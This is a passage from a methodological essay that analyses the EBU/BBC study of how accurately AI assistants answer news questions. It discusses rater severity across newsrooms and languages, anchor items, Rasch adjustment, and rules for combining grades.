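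The organisers started with questions that people had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They kept the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, all 22 put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, adding a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting, such as "Use NPR sources where possible".

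The Finnish broadcaster Yle did this in Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of up to 120 answers, or up to 2,760 in all. The organisers excluded refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to grade, which left 2,709. Some broadcasters added questions of local interest, but the main percentages exclude the 353 answers to those questions.

### The scale, the briefings and the checks

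The EBU and the BBC had 271 journalists grade whole answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", meaning value judgments added by the assistant that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. A separate question covered the accuracy of direct quotes. For each criterion, the options were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know".

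For accuracy, an error was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", the test that the Lindhaven codebook borrowed. The study didn't specify which reader either. The organisers also defined a significant issue, for all the criteria, as one that "would have a material or significant impact" on the aspect of the answer being rated. An error that might mislead only a few readers is significant under the accuracy wording, but perhaps not under the general definition.

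The journalists received written and video instructions, with examples of "some" and "significant" issues for each question. A coordinator at each broadcaster also briefed them. The organisers hid the assistants' names, but the journalists may sometimes have guessed them from the answers. Several broadcasters remarked on Copilot's short answers and Perplexity's long lists of sources, and Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to it.

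Even perfect blinding would prevent bias only in the comparison between assistants, because every journalist knew that an AI system had written the answer and that it might misrepresent their employer. The broadcasters also have a stake in the overall result, since they are pressing regulators to act on AI and news, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. This doesn't make any particular grade wrong, but Krippendorff warns against using raters who have such a stake.

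After the grading, a project team at each broadcaster checked that every "significant" grade had clear evidence and the right classification. The team compared similar cases and, where necessary, consulted the journalist or the central organisers. The organisers then made a further check. These checks should have removed many false alarms, but the organisers describe no equivalent search for serious errors that journalists had missed.

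None of the checks measured agreement between journalists. The report gives no agreement coefficient and doesn't mention any answers that two journalists graded independently. Readers therefore can't tell how often a second journalist would have judged severity differently.

### The results, and what moves them

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The 20% for accuracy combines the general accuracy question with the one about direct quotes. The rate was 17% on the general question alone, which is the only one used in the last two columns of this table.

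| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant inaccuracy | Minor or significant inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 94 of 675 (14%) | 338 of 675 (50%) |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 111 of 681 (16%) | 311 of 681 (46%) |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 124 of 675 (18%) | 306 of 675 (45%) |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 135 of 678 (20%) | 349 of 678 (51%) |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 464 of 2,709 (17%) | 1,304 of 2,709 (48%) |

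Gemini did by far the worst overall because of its sourcing, although it had the fewest significant inaccuracies. The organisers counted every answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would be about 34% instead of 45%.

The prompts asked for a named broadcaster's sources, which most people don't do when they ask a question, and this may have made Gemini look worse than it would to ordinary users. In 54% of Gemini's answers, a claim about sources was wrong or impossible to verify, typically because the answer credited the broadcaster named in the prompt. The rate was no higher than 4% for any other assistant. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the request by naming the broadcaster without using its articles.

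The accuracy ranking depends on whether minor inaccuracies count. Gemini had the fewest significant inaccuracies but the largest number of minor ones, 244. If both kinds count, Gemini falls from first place to third, just ahead of ChatGPT, and Copilot moves from third to first. Journalists also found significant problems with direct quotes in 20% of the Gemini answers that contained quotes, but in only 4% of Copilot's. When these problems are included, all four assistants are nearly level, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

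The overall rate of significant accuracy issues is just as sensitive. The journalists gave 840 answers the grade "some issues" for accuracy. If they had graded a quarter of these as significant, the rate would have risen from 17% to 25%, and if they had downgraded a quarter of the significant cases to "some issues", it would have fallen to 13%. Without a measure of agreement, it's hard to know whether a shift of that size is likely, but reasonable editors might grade many of the report's examples either way. For instance, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered this "a very relevant nuance".

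Some errors could also fall under more than one criterion. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. The organisers present this as missing context, but the answer also misstates how many events the researchers analysed. A team that classified such cases as inaccuracies would report a higher error rate for accuracy and perhaps a lower one for context.

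A few weeks later, a University of Zurich study with a different codebook found much more favourable results for two of the same assistants. For *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Perplexity news questions in German and French. They graded the answers to 48 specific questions as mostly or fully correct, partly false, or mostly or fully false, and placed more than 90% in the top category. In the EBU study, journalists found at least a minor inaccuracy in 49% of the answers from these two assistants.

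Many of the Zurich questions were only about whether a statement was true, which may have made them easier. The scale probably matters too. The Zurich researchers checked whether the answer to the question was correct, not how faithfully it represented its sources. An answer with a wrong detail could still be graded "mostly correct". The Lindhaven bridge answer would probably get the top grade in Zurich, and at best "some issues" from the broadcasters.

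### From 26% to 67%

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% for one team to 67% for another. Some variation was inevitable because each team graded only about 118 answers. If every team had the same underlying rate of 45%, the standard error of a team's result would be √(0.45 × 0.55 / 118), or 4.6 percentage points, and 95% of teams would fall between 36% and 54%. The last column of this table gives the same calculation for each criterion.

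| Significant issues with | All teams | Lowest and highest team | Expected from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 26% to 67% | 36% to 54% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8% to 40% | 13% to 27% |
| Direct quotes, where present | 12% | 2% to 25% | 3% to 22% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% | 23% to 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% to 24% | 8% to 20% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% | 2% to 11% |

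With 23 teams, about one should fall outside the expected range by chance, but not as far outside as 26% or 67%. Direct quotes are the exception, with a spread close to what sampling alone would produce. This is probably because journalists can compare a quote with its source word for word, which leaves less room to be strict or lenient. However, each team had only about 46 answers with quotes, so sampling noise could hide real differences between teams.

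The two extremes give a rough estimate of how much the teams differed. The highest and lowest of 23 values from a normal distribution are, on average, 3.9 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 41 points suggests a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, or 9.6 after removing sampling variation. The usual margin of error for the headline figure, based on 2,709 answers, is about 2 points either way. If the 23 teams are treated as a sample of newsrooms that might have done the grading, the margin is closer to 5 points, giving a range of roughly 40% to 50%.

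The spread between teams probably comes from things a whole team shares, such as its coordinator's briefing, its newsroom's idea of a material error, or the answers it had to grade. A few unusually strict journalists are a less likely cause. Teams averaged about 12 journalists. If those journalists varied in leniency as much as HealthBench's physicians, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the team averages would vary by only about 2 points. Individual journalists' failure rates would need a standard deviation of more than 30 points to produce the observed spread.

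The time journalists had may also have affected how many errors they found. They said that checking a single answer could take several hours, partly because the assistants' sources were hard to trace. A team that gave its journalists an afternoon to check ten answers would probably have found fewer errors than one that gave them a week.

The EBU acknowledges that differences in how teams interpreted the questions and the scale are "likely to contribute to some of the variation". In principle, differences in where teams drew the line between minor and significant inaccuracies could alone account for the whole range in accuracy. About half of all answers contained at least a minor inaccuracy, so a team that considered most of them significant could report 40%, while a more lenient team that found the same errors could report 8%. If this explained the range, the teams with the most "significant"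 grades should have the fewest "some issues" grades. The organisers could check this with their data, but they published the "some issues" counts only by assistant.

### Rater, newsroom, language and answer

Each team graded only the answers it had generated, in its own working language and with its own name in the prompt, so differences in strictness cannot be separated from other explanations. If one team reports twice as many errors as another, its journalists may be stricter, the assistants may be worse in its language, its website may be harder for the assistants to use, or it may have happened to receive worse answers. Having every team grade some of the same answers would have helped to tell these apart.

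Nine of the 14 languages, including Georgian and Lithuanian, had only one team, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the newsroom. English had four teams, and two of them published their own rates. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that the German international broadcaster, which graded in English, found significant issues in 53% of answers. The BBC's rate was 37%, including its local questions. This 16-point gap is larger than sampling would normally produce, and language can't explain it. For accuracy, the gap was only four points (29% and 25%), which could easily be due to chance. The two newsrooms therefore seem to have differed mainly in how they graded other criteria, or in how well the answers they received met those criteria.

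Answers to the same question differed. When Radio-Canada asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT replied that he had, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When VRT asked in Dutch, Perplexity replied that his main target was the European Union. These were different assistants, so this doesn't prove that location or language changed the answer. The EBU names whether they do as a question for future research.

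One comparison in the report doesn't depend on the journalists' judgment. A search for "http" shows whether an answer contains a link, and answers in English were more likely to contain one than answers in other languages. The organisers counted a missing link as a significant sourcing issue, so at least part of the spread in sourcing ratings reflects real differences between answers, but there is no comparable check for accuracy.

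### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had already run a similar test on its own, which makes it the only broadcaster with results from two dates. In December 2024, 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 news questions on seven criteria, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. They found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. In the 2025 round, 37% of 237 answers had significant issues.

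The fall is too large to be due to sampling chance. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 22 points. The improvement in accuracy is much less certain. The rate of accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but the interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of one. Most of the improvement came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

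Several things changed between the rounds besides the assistants' quality. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 and free ones in 2025, which probably made the second test harder for them. But the organisers had to choose the 2025 questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly. These changes work in opposite directions, and the results don't show which had more effect.

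The graders may also have changed. Owen (2025) reports for Nieman Lab that the BBC described its first reviewers as experts in the topics of the questions. The international report describes its 271 graders only as journalists. The second round also had new briefing materials, and the organisers mention small differences in method and definitions. The BBC doesn't report having its 2025 journalists regrade any of the 2024 answers, so a change in the graders' strictness would look the same as a change in the assistants.

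The strongest evidence of real improvement again comes from counting links. In the first round, 25 of the BBC's answers, most of them from Gemini, had no direct link. In the second, only one answer lacked a link. That change could account for as many as six or seven points of the 14-point fall in the error rate, from 51% to 37%, depending on how many of those answers had other significant problems. Adding links helps people who want to check an answer, but a reader who sees the lower error rate may well assume that the assistants got many more facts right.

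### "Regardless of language or territory"

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content 45%* (2025), continues "of the time – regardless of language or territory". The data support this if it means that every team found serious problems, because the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across teams. But the headline also wrongly suggests that the rate was about 45% everywhere. The EBU's full report states that the organisers didn't design the study to compare countries or languages. The study therefore can't show whether language affects accuracy.

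"Misrepresent news content" also covers more than it suggests, because the 45% includes answers whose only significant fault was a missing link or too little context. The phrase better fits a narrower figure in the report. Among answers that used or referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% introduced a significant inaccuracy into it, including altered or invented quotes.

The AI companies' published responses don't address the grading. Reuters reported in The Express Tribune (2025) that it had asked the companies for comment, and it cited an earlier statement on Gemini's website welcoming feedback. DW repeated a statement that OpenAI gave the BBC in February 2025, after the first round, about helping ChatGPT users find good content through links and attribution. Neither company disputes particular grades in these statements, so the public has no outside test of how many grades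 would hold up if challenged.

When the study appeared, the EBU was looking for ways to repeat it on a rolling basis. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Advanced Television's account of an event at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, still used the study's October 2025 percentages the following summer. By then the percentages described the products as they had been a year earlier. The study tested the default free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had replaced that model as the default before the report came out.

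### Findings that don't depend on the severity line

Some of the study's comparisons remain valid despite the differences between teams. Every team graded all four assistants, so a team's strictness or leniency affected the results for all of them. Differences in strictness therefore can't explain why Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers when no other assistant exceeded 24%.

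The same reasoning applies to the questions, because each one went to every team. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants clearly had more trouble with changing figures and contested descriptions than with settled facts, although journalists may also find more to disagree about in a long answer about tariffs than in a short one about football.

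The most lasting part of the study may be its collection of documented errors, each listed with the assistant, the broadcaster and the question. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. Perplexity attributed quotes about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors to a union leader and the city council, but the BBC couldn't find two of the quotes anywhere and found that Perplexity had altered another.

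Anyone can check these cases against the sources, and they would be errors under almost any codebook. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts such cases into 38 types. Eight of these concern accuracy, including outdated information, confused chronology and false causal links. In one example of false scope, ChatGPT claimed that the UK and Europe together had seen only seven cases of bird flu, but the figure was for the UK alone.

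The types overlap, and a collection of examples can't show how common each one is, but it can improve the next codebook. A journalist deciding what "materially mislead" means could compare a doubtful answer with a real example of the same kind of error, provided the organisers also publish each example's grade and the reason for it.

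## Making grades comparable across institutions and languages

The broadcasters' results ranged from 26% to 67%, but no two teams graded the same answers, so nobody can tell how much of that gap came from differences between graders. Two teams' error rates are comparable only if the teams use the same unit, categories, severity threshold and standard of evidence. A common codebook usually settles the unit and the categories, but teams can still differ in where they set the severity threshold and how long they search for evidence.

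However good a codebook is, the organisers can't show that two teams apply it the same way unless both teams have graded some of the same answers or some raters have worked for both.

### Agreement within a team and between teams

Researchers who compare news coverage across countries have long had this problem, which Peter and Lauf examine in *Reliability in cross-national content analysis* (2003). Such projects can test their coders in a single project language, often English, or in the coders' native languages. A project-language test lets the organisers compare everyone on the same texts. But a Finnish journalist who would notice a misleading nuance in Finnish may miss it in English, so her result may be a poor guide to her normal work. A native-language test covers the work she will do, but it only measures her agreement with other Finnish readers.

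Raters can agree closely within each team even when the teams disagree with each other. Suppose two teams grade the same 100 answers, and the raters within each team agree perfectly. One team flags 30 answers, and the other flags 10 of those 30. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 within each team but 0.38 between them, and the first team's error rate is three times the second's.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, has procedures for checking agreement between graders within and across countries. About a third of its questions are open-ended, so people in each country grade the students' answers. According to the OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report*, an international consortium wrote the coding guides and trained coders from different countries before both the field trial and the main survey. The OECD then measured agreement within countries and ran a separate international review.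 For the 2022 test, it again reported reliability within and across countries, using answers that at least two people had graded.

Some comparative projects check less than this. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* examines the Comparative Manifesto Project, a widely used source of data on parties' policy positions, and notes that nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by one coder. If each country has its own coder, measured differences between two countries' parties may partly reflect differences in how the coders grade.

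*Inter-Coder Reliability*, the documentation of a multilingual coding project, describes a small test held before the main work. Each coder judged whether 150 items were relevant to the topic, in the languages they would later code in, and the organisers compared each coder's decisions with the majority's. This identifies coders who often disagree with the majority, but it doesn't detect a bias that all the coders share.

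### Translating the codebook

Raters who don't work in the project language need a translated codebook, which organisers usually check by back-translation. For a Finnish version, one translator translates the English codebook, another who hasn't seen the original translates it back, and the organisers compare the two English versions. This takes two translators for each language and catches plain mistakes, such as a missing "not".

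Back-translation often misses differences in emphasis. A translator might replace "significant" with a word that means "large in amount", and a second translator might turn it back into "significant". The English versions would match, but raters working from the translation might pass a small error with serious consequences. A better test is to have raters in each language grade the codebook's worked examples without seeing the official grades. If the Finnish raters pass an example that the codebook fails, the organisers know which rule to check.

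Organisers can also write the rules in more than one language from the start. *Conducting Qualitative Content Analysis Across Languages and Cultures* describes how its author developed one set of categories to suit both American and German texts on security policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Drafting in 14 languages would be slow, but drafting in two or three unrelated ones should expose many of the words that don't translate well.

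Sometimes a category doesn't carry over from one language to another. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), native speakers of five languages checked labels for phrases in which an AI system either affirms a factual error or pushes back against it. In a few cases they disagreed with the English labels or found that the distinction didn't quite fit their language. The two speakers of each language still agreed well, with kappas of at least 0.80, but they were revising existing English labels, which probably raised their agreement. They also came from the research team and its personal networks, and Krippendorff warns against relying on such close acquaintances.

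### Answers, raters and cases in common

Anchor items are the most direct way to compare how teams grade. The organisers choose a set of answers, translate them into every language and have every team grade them. If one team flags 50 of 100 anchors and another flags 30, the teams differ in how they grade, provided the translations are equivalent.

That condition can easily fail. In the example where an answer said a court "threw out" the case against a mayor, the case had ended on a technicality. A careful translator may replace the misleading phrase with the exact legal term for a procedural dismissal. The team that grades this version will look lenient, although it had nothing to flag. Translators can also introduce errors, or correct a wrong date out of habit. They therefore need a note on each anchor identifying the doubtful passage, with an instruction to preserve it.

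Someone also has to check the translations. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators graded translations with a reduced version of the MQM scheme, then answered a control question about whether they had captured all the important errors. The same procedure would work for anchors. In *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), native speakers reviewed machine translations, and the researchers dropped any that were wrong, unnatural or changed in meaning. Dropping bad translations is sensible, but it changes the mix of anchors. A wrong date is easier to translate than a misleading turn of phrase, so the remaining anchors may mostly contain errors that teams hardly disagree about.

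Bilingual raters can help compare teams' grades without translating the answers. Suppose a Finnish team fails 40% of the answers it grades and a Swedish team fails 25%, but a journalist who reads both languages fails 30% of a random sample from each. The teams probably differ in strictness, and the answers are probably similar in quality. However, this comparison depends on the journalist being equally strict in both languages, and someone who works in two newsrooms may pick up the habits of each. Bilingual raters are also scarce. If no one can grade both Georgian and Finnish answers, the organisers have to compare each team with one that works in a third language, and the uncertainties of the two comparisons add up.

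Teams that share a language can grade random samples of each other's answers. The only added work is the grading itself, and the samples represent the teams' normal work better than hand-picked anchors would. But nine of the 14 languages in the broadcasters' study had only one team, so an exchange couldn't have linked those teams to any other.

Organisers can also give raters short invented cases, known as anchoring vignettes. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues described the method for surveys in 2004. In one of their examples, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico, although Mexico was a democracy. The researchers also asked respondents to rate invented people with varying political influence. When they compared each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the invented people, Mexico ranked above China.

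For AI answers, vignettes could describe a chatbot giving a voter-registration deadline that is one day too early, one day too late, or a week too late. The case at which a rater switches from "minor" to "significant" shows that rater's threshold, and each case takes only a minute or two to grade. The method assumes that raters understand the cases alike and apply the same standard to them as to real answers. It also doesn't test how well raters find errors, because each vignette states the error. A team that grades vignettes strictly may still report few errors if its journalists don't look hard for them.

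### Separating strict raters from bad answers

Once teams share some answers, a statistical model can use the overlap to adjust the rest of their grades. The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, where examiners mark different students' essays. Shin, Li and colleagues, in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, used it to evaluate an AI programming tutor. Without their additional terms for what the student had asked, the equation is:

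log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − s

P is the probability that a rater marks a criterion as met, θ is the quality of the response, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and s is the severity of the rater. The left-hand side is the log-odds, measured in units called logits. If θ is 1 and both b and s are 0, P is 73%. If a stricter rater with a severity of 1 grades the same response, P falls to 50%.

Two experts graded 249 exchanges between students and the tutor on five criteria, which gave 2,490 grades. One marked criteria as met 63.9% of the time and the other 62.7%. The model estimated their severities at −0.036 and +0.036, which amounts to a difference of less than two percentage points. Their similar severity isn't surprising, since they had trained together, compared their grades on 20 exchanges and met again halfway through. It gives no reason to expect similar severity from graders in different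 newsrooms who have never met.

A single severity figure for each expert can also hide differences that go in opposite directions. The first expert judged that the tutor had located the student's mistake in 54.2% of exchanges, against 48.2% for the second. The second expert was more lenient about whether the suggested next step was correct, accepting it 86.7% of the time, against 82.7% for the first. These differences largely cancel out in the overall severities, but they would matter to anyone publishing a separate error rate for each criterion.

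The severity estimates fit the raw rates, but the difficulty estimates need more caution. The experts marked "mistake identification" as met more often than "providing guidance", roughly 52% to 40%, yet the model's estimates make identification much harder. When both raters grade every response on every criterion, the criterion met less often should normally have the higher difficulty estimate, so some of the published figures are probably wrong.

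The adjustment matters more when teams differ. In an invented example, the Lindhaven newsroom and one in Marvik, where people speak another language, each grade their own set of answers and the same 120 anchors.

| | Lindhaven | Marvik |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers flagged | 40% | 25% |
| Anchors flagged | 60 of 120 | 40 of 120 |
| Estimated severity, in logits | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Own answers flagged, after adjustment | 32% | 32% |

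On the anchors, the odds of a flag are 60 to 60 in Lindhaven and 40 to 80 in Marvik, so Lindhaven's odds are twice as high. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is split equally between the two teams' severities. On the teams' own answers, the odds are 40 to 60 in Lindhaven and 25 to 75 in Marvik, again twice as high in Lindhaven. Strictness therefore explains the whole 15-point gap. If Marvik had also flagged 60 anchors, the severities would have been equal and the gap would have remained.

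This calculation treats all the answers in a set as alike. The full model estimates a quality for each answer, so its figures would differ somewhat. The adjusted rate is also only what a rater halfway between the two teams in severity would report, and the model can't show that this is the right level of severity.

For scales with more than two grades, *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the odds of one grade against the grade below it. The equation subtracts a threshold for each step between grades, and these thresholds are estimated separately for each rater. On a scale of "significant", "minor" and "no inaccuracies", the threshold between the first two grades and the rater's overall severity together give a number for where that rater draws the line between significant and minor inaccuracies.

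The researchers applied the model to ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries. By raw averages, a system called T5 had the highest score of the AI systems compared. After adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written reference summaries. But the researchers fitted the model separately to each system because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't guarantee a common scale, so the new ranking is less secure than it looks. Their estimates also suggest that a rater's severity could change from one system to another, which a model with one severity per rater would miss.

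*Rating the Raters* (2026) argues that when the model fits poorly, researchers should question the items, the raters or the concept being measured rather than adjust the model. If a team is strict only about politics, for instance, a single correction would leave its political grades too strict and make its sports grades too lenient. Raters can also differ in consistency. In *What makes experts reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues study a democracy database with more than 3,000 expert contributors, using a model that estimates each expert's reliability as well as the trait being rated. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed this family of models.

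No model can replace having different groups of raters score some of the same answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that estimation runs into trouble if one group scores answers that nobody else scores, and the broadcasters divided their work this way.

### Errors marked in 14 languages

The largest published set of agreement figures for AI errors in many languages comes from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to build software that detects hallucinations. Native or proficient speakers prepared questions from Wikipedia pages and collected answers from 38 AI models (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). Raters then marked every passage that Wikipedia didn't support. They had to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, and to focus on words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs.

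| Language | Agreement | Language | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | Farsi | 0.75 |
| French | 0.81 | Basque | 0.74 |
| Catalan | 0.80 | German | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | Czech | 0.71 |
| Finnish | 0.79 | Chinese | 0.58 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | Spanish | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | English | 0.49 |

The measure takes every character that at least one rater marked and averages the share of raters who marked it. It doesn't correct for chance, and it depends on the number of raters. If no two raters mark any of the same text, the score is 0.33 with three raters, 0.17 with six and 0.08 with 12. Most languages had three raters, but Spanish had six, Chinese up to six and English up to 12.

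Vázquez and colleagues recalculated the scores for these three languages with fewer raters. Agreement rose, but the larger pools didn't account for all of the disagreement. Working conditions may explain some of the rest. The English and Chinese raters each marked only about 20 answers and had no briefing, whereas in most languages the same three people marked every answer after a briefing. But the Spanish raters were briefed too, and their agreement was still only 0.51. The researchers also wonder whether hallucinations differ in languages with more training data, but the high agreement in French and Italian is evidence against that.

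All these figures describe agreement within a language. Italian raters could mark twice as much text as French raters for the same kind of error, and agreement within each group could still be above 0.80. We can't rule this out from the data, because the languages had different questions, different AI models and largely different Wikipedia pages. About 75% of the Hindi items had no equivalent in other languages, and a single model wrote more than 85% of the Hindi test answers. The organisers also picked answers that seemed to contain errors, so the share of marked text isn't an error rate.

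They checked 100 other outputs in each of nine languages and counted 97 factual errors in Arabic but 46 in Basque. The models differed, and the Basque outputs also contained 68 fluency errors, which may have made some of their claims hard for readers to understand. The lower count therefore doesn't show that AI systems are more truthful in Basque.

More recent datasets don't settle the comparison between languages either. Abdaljalil and colleagues used the same English source material for all four of their languages, which removes one source of difference. Two native speakers of each language labelled errors that a model had inserted, and their kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. But inserting errors often broke the grammar in Turkish and Hindi, and raters had to reject those items. The pairs of raters therefore had somewhat different tasks, so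 the lower kappa for Hindi doesn't show that those raters were less careful.

For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers. The researchers kept a marked passage only if every reviewer agreed it was wrong. This rule removes many false alarms, but it doesn't give the countries a common threshold for what counts as an error, because two strict raters will confirm more errors than two lenient ones. All the raters are proficient in English, so having them grade the same English answers would be a fairly easy way to compare their strictness.

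### A design for 20 teams

Suppose 20 newsrooms work in 14 languages, and each plans to grade 120 answers of its own. The organisers could aim for 100 anchors. If two teams typically disagree about 20% of the anchors, close to the rate for HealthBench's physicians, the organisers could estimate the gap between a team's failure rate and the average of the others to within about six percentage points. The margin would be about nine points with 50 anchors and about three with 400. The broadcasters' rates appeared to vary with a standard deviation of nearly ten points, so 100 anchors should be enough to identify unusually strict or lenient teams, but not to rank teams that are close together.

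The anchors should be real answers about international topics, since a newsroom in Tbilisi may not know enough about Spanish housing law to grade an answer about it. Roughly half should contain an error, including many borderline cases. The organisers should draw them from at least four languages so that the English-speaking teams aren't the only ones reading originals. They should start with 120 candidates and expect to drop some that don't translate well. Translating all 120 into 13 other languages would produce 1,560 translations, and checking them at 15 minutes each would take 390 hours.

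A bilingual rater for each language can test the translations further by grading 20 anchors in both the original and the translation, a few weeks apart. If the grades change more often than when the same rater regrades an unchanged answer, the translations are probably altering the errors.

Before grading starts, every journalist grades ten vignettes, and the teams discuss the results and revise the codebook. They shouldn't discuss the anchors. Each team then grades all 100 anchors, mixed in with its own answers throughout the grading period, and every journalist grades at least a few. A second journalist independently grades 30 of them. This adds 130 grades per team and 2,600 in all, slightly more than the 2,400 for the teams' own answers. Supplying the relevant sources with half of the anchors would save time and help explain differences between teams. If a team flags too few errors only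 when it has to find the sources itself, it probably needs more time rather than a different severity threshold.

The organisers can then calculate alpha within teams, using the 600 pairs of grades from the second journalists, and alpha between teams, using all 20 teams' grades of the anchors. If agreement is much higher within teams than between them, the newsrooms have different standards. A Rasch model with a severity for each team and each journalist can adjust the error rates. The organisers should publish the adjusted rates next to the raw ones, with intervals that include the uncertainty in the severities.

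The organisers should also check whether any anchor gets unexpected grades in only one language, which often points to a translation problem, and whether any team is strict about some topics or assistants but not others. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports another useful check, which is whether measurement error is small enough for the model's estimates to distinguish between items. If removing a handful of anchors changes which teams appear strict, the anchor set is too small or too uneven to support the adjustment, and the organisers should publish only the raw rates, without comparing teams.

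## From rater error to a wrong percentage

Anchor items can show that one newsroom is stricter than another, but not how far either newsroom's error rate is from the true one. That gap depends on how many real errors the raters miss, how many good answers they flag by mistake, and what the organisers do when grades conflict.

### From several grades to one label

When raters disagree, the final rate depends heavily on how their grades are combined, as a hospital study shows. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012), 30 physicians read the same 319 reports about patients who did badly after leaving hospital. They scored from 1 to 6 how likely it was that medical care, rather than the illness, had caused the problem, and a score of 4 or more counted as an "adverse event". All the physicians had standardised training, yet one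 flagged 7% of the cases and another flagged 68%.

| Rule for combining the 30 grades | Cases that count as adverse events |
|---|---|
| All 30 physicians must flag the case | 0% |
| A majority must flag it | 34.8% |
| No single label: average of the 30 individual rates | 39.7% |
| A model weights physicians by their estimated accuracy | 46.4% |
| One flag is enough | 97.8% |

The rule for combining grades matters for small panels too. Suppose 30% of AI answers contain a significant error, and each rater independently flags 80% of those answers and 10% of the others. If two raters grade every answer and the organisers use the stricter grade, they will report 42%. If they require both raters to flag an answer, they will report 20%. A majority vote among three raters gives 29%, and a single rater gives 31%. These are equally close to the true figure, but the single rater's result is close only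 because missed errors and false flags nearly cancel out. The single rater mislabels 13% of the answers, compared with 5% for the majority vote.

If a senior editor decides the cases where two such raters disagree, that editor alone determines the grade for 22% of the answers. An editor who flags 60% of real errors and 3% of good answers would bring the final error rate to 26%, and one who flags 95% of real errors and 25% of good answers would bring it to 32%. The editor never sees the answers that both raters got wrong.

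Discussion can help raters correct their own errors. *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* reports that agreement between people rating texts for a systematic review rose from 45% to 88% after they talked, because they noticed mistakes and misreadings. But according to *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, earlier studies of scientific peer review found that discussion raised agreement only within a group. Agreement between two groups that separately discussed the same submission didn't improve, and often fell.

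The figure from before the discussion is therefore a better guide to how a new rater would grade. Organisers can also report how many grades changed in each direction, since changing mostly from "significant" to "minor" lowers the published rate. Training rounds, in which raters compare their grades on practice answers, can similarly shift where raters draw the line between "significant" and "minor" before grading starts.

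### Weighting raters by their accuracy

The model in the table belongs to a family that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced in 1979 for combining grades without a trusted standard. It uses two measures of a rater's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real errors the rater flags, and specificity is the share of error-free units the rater leaves unflagged.

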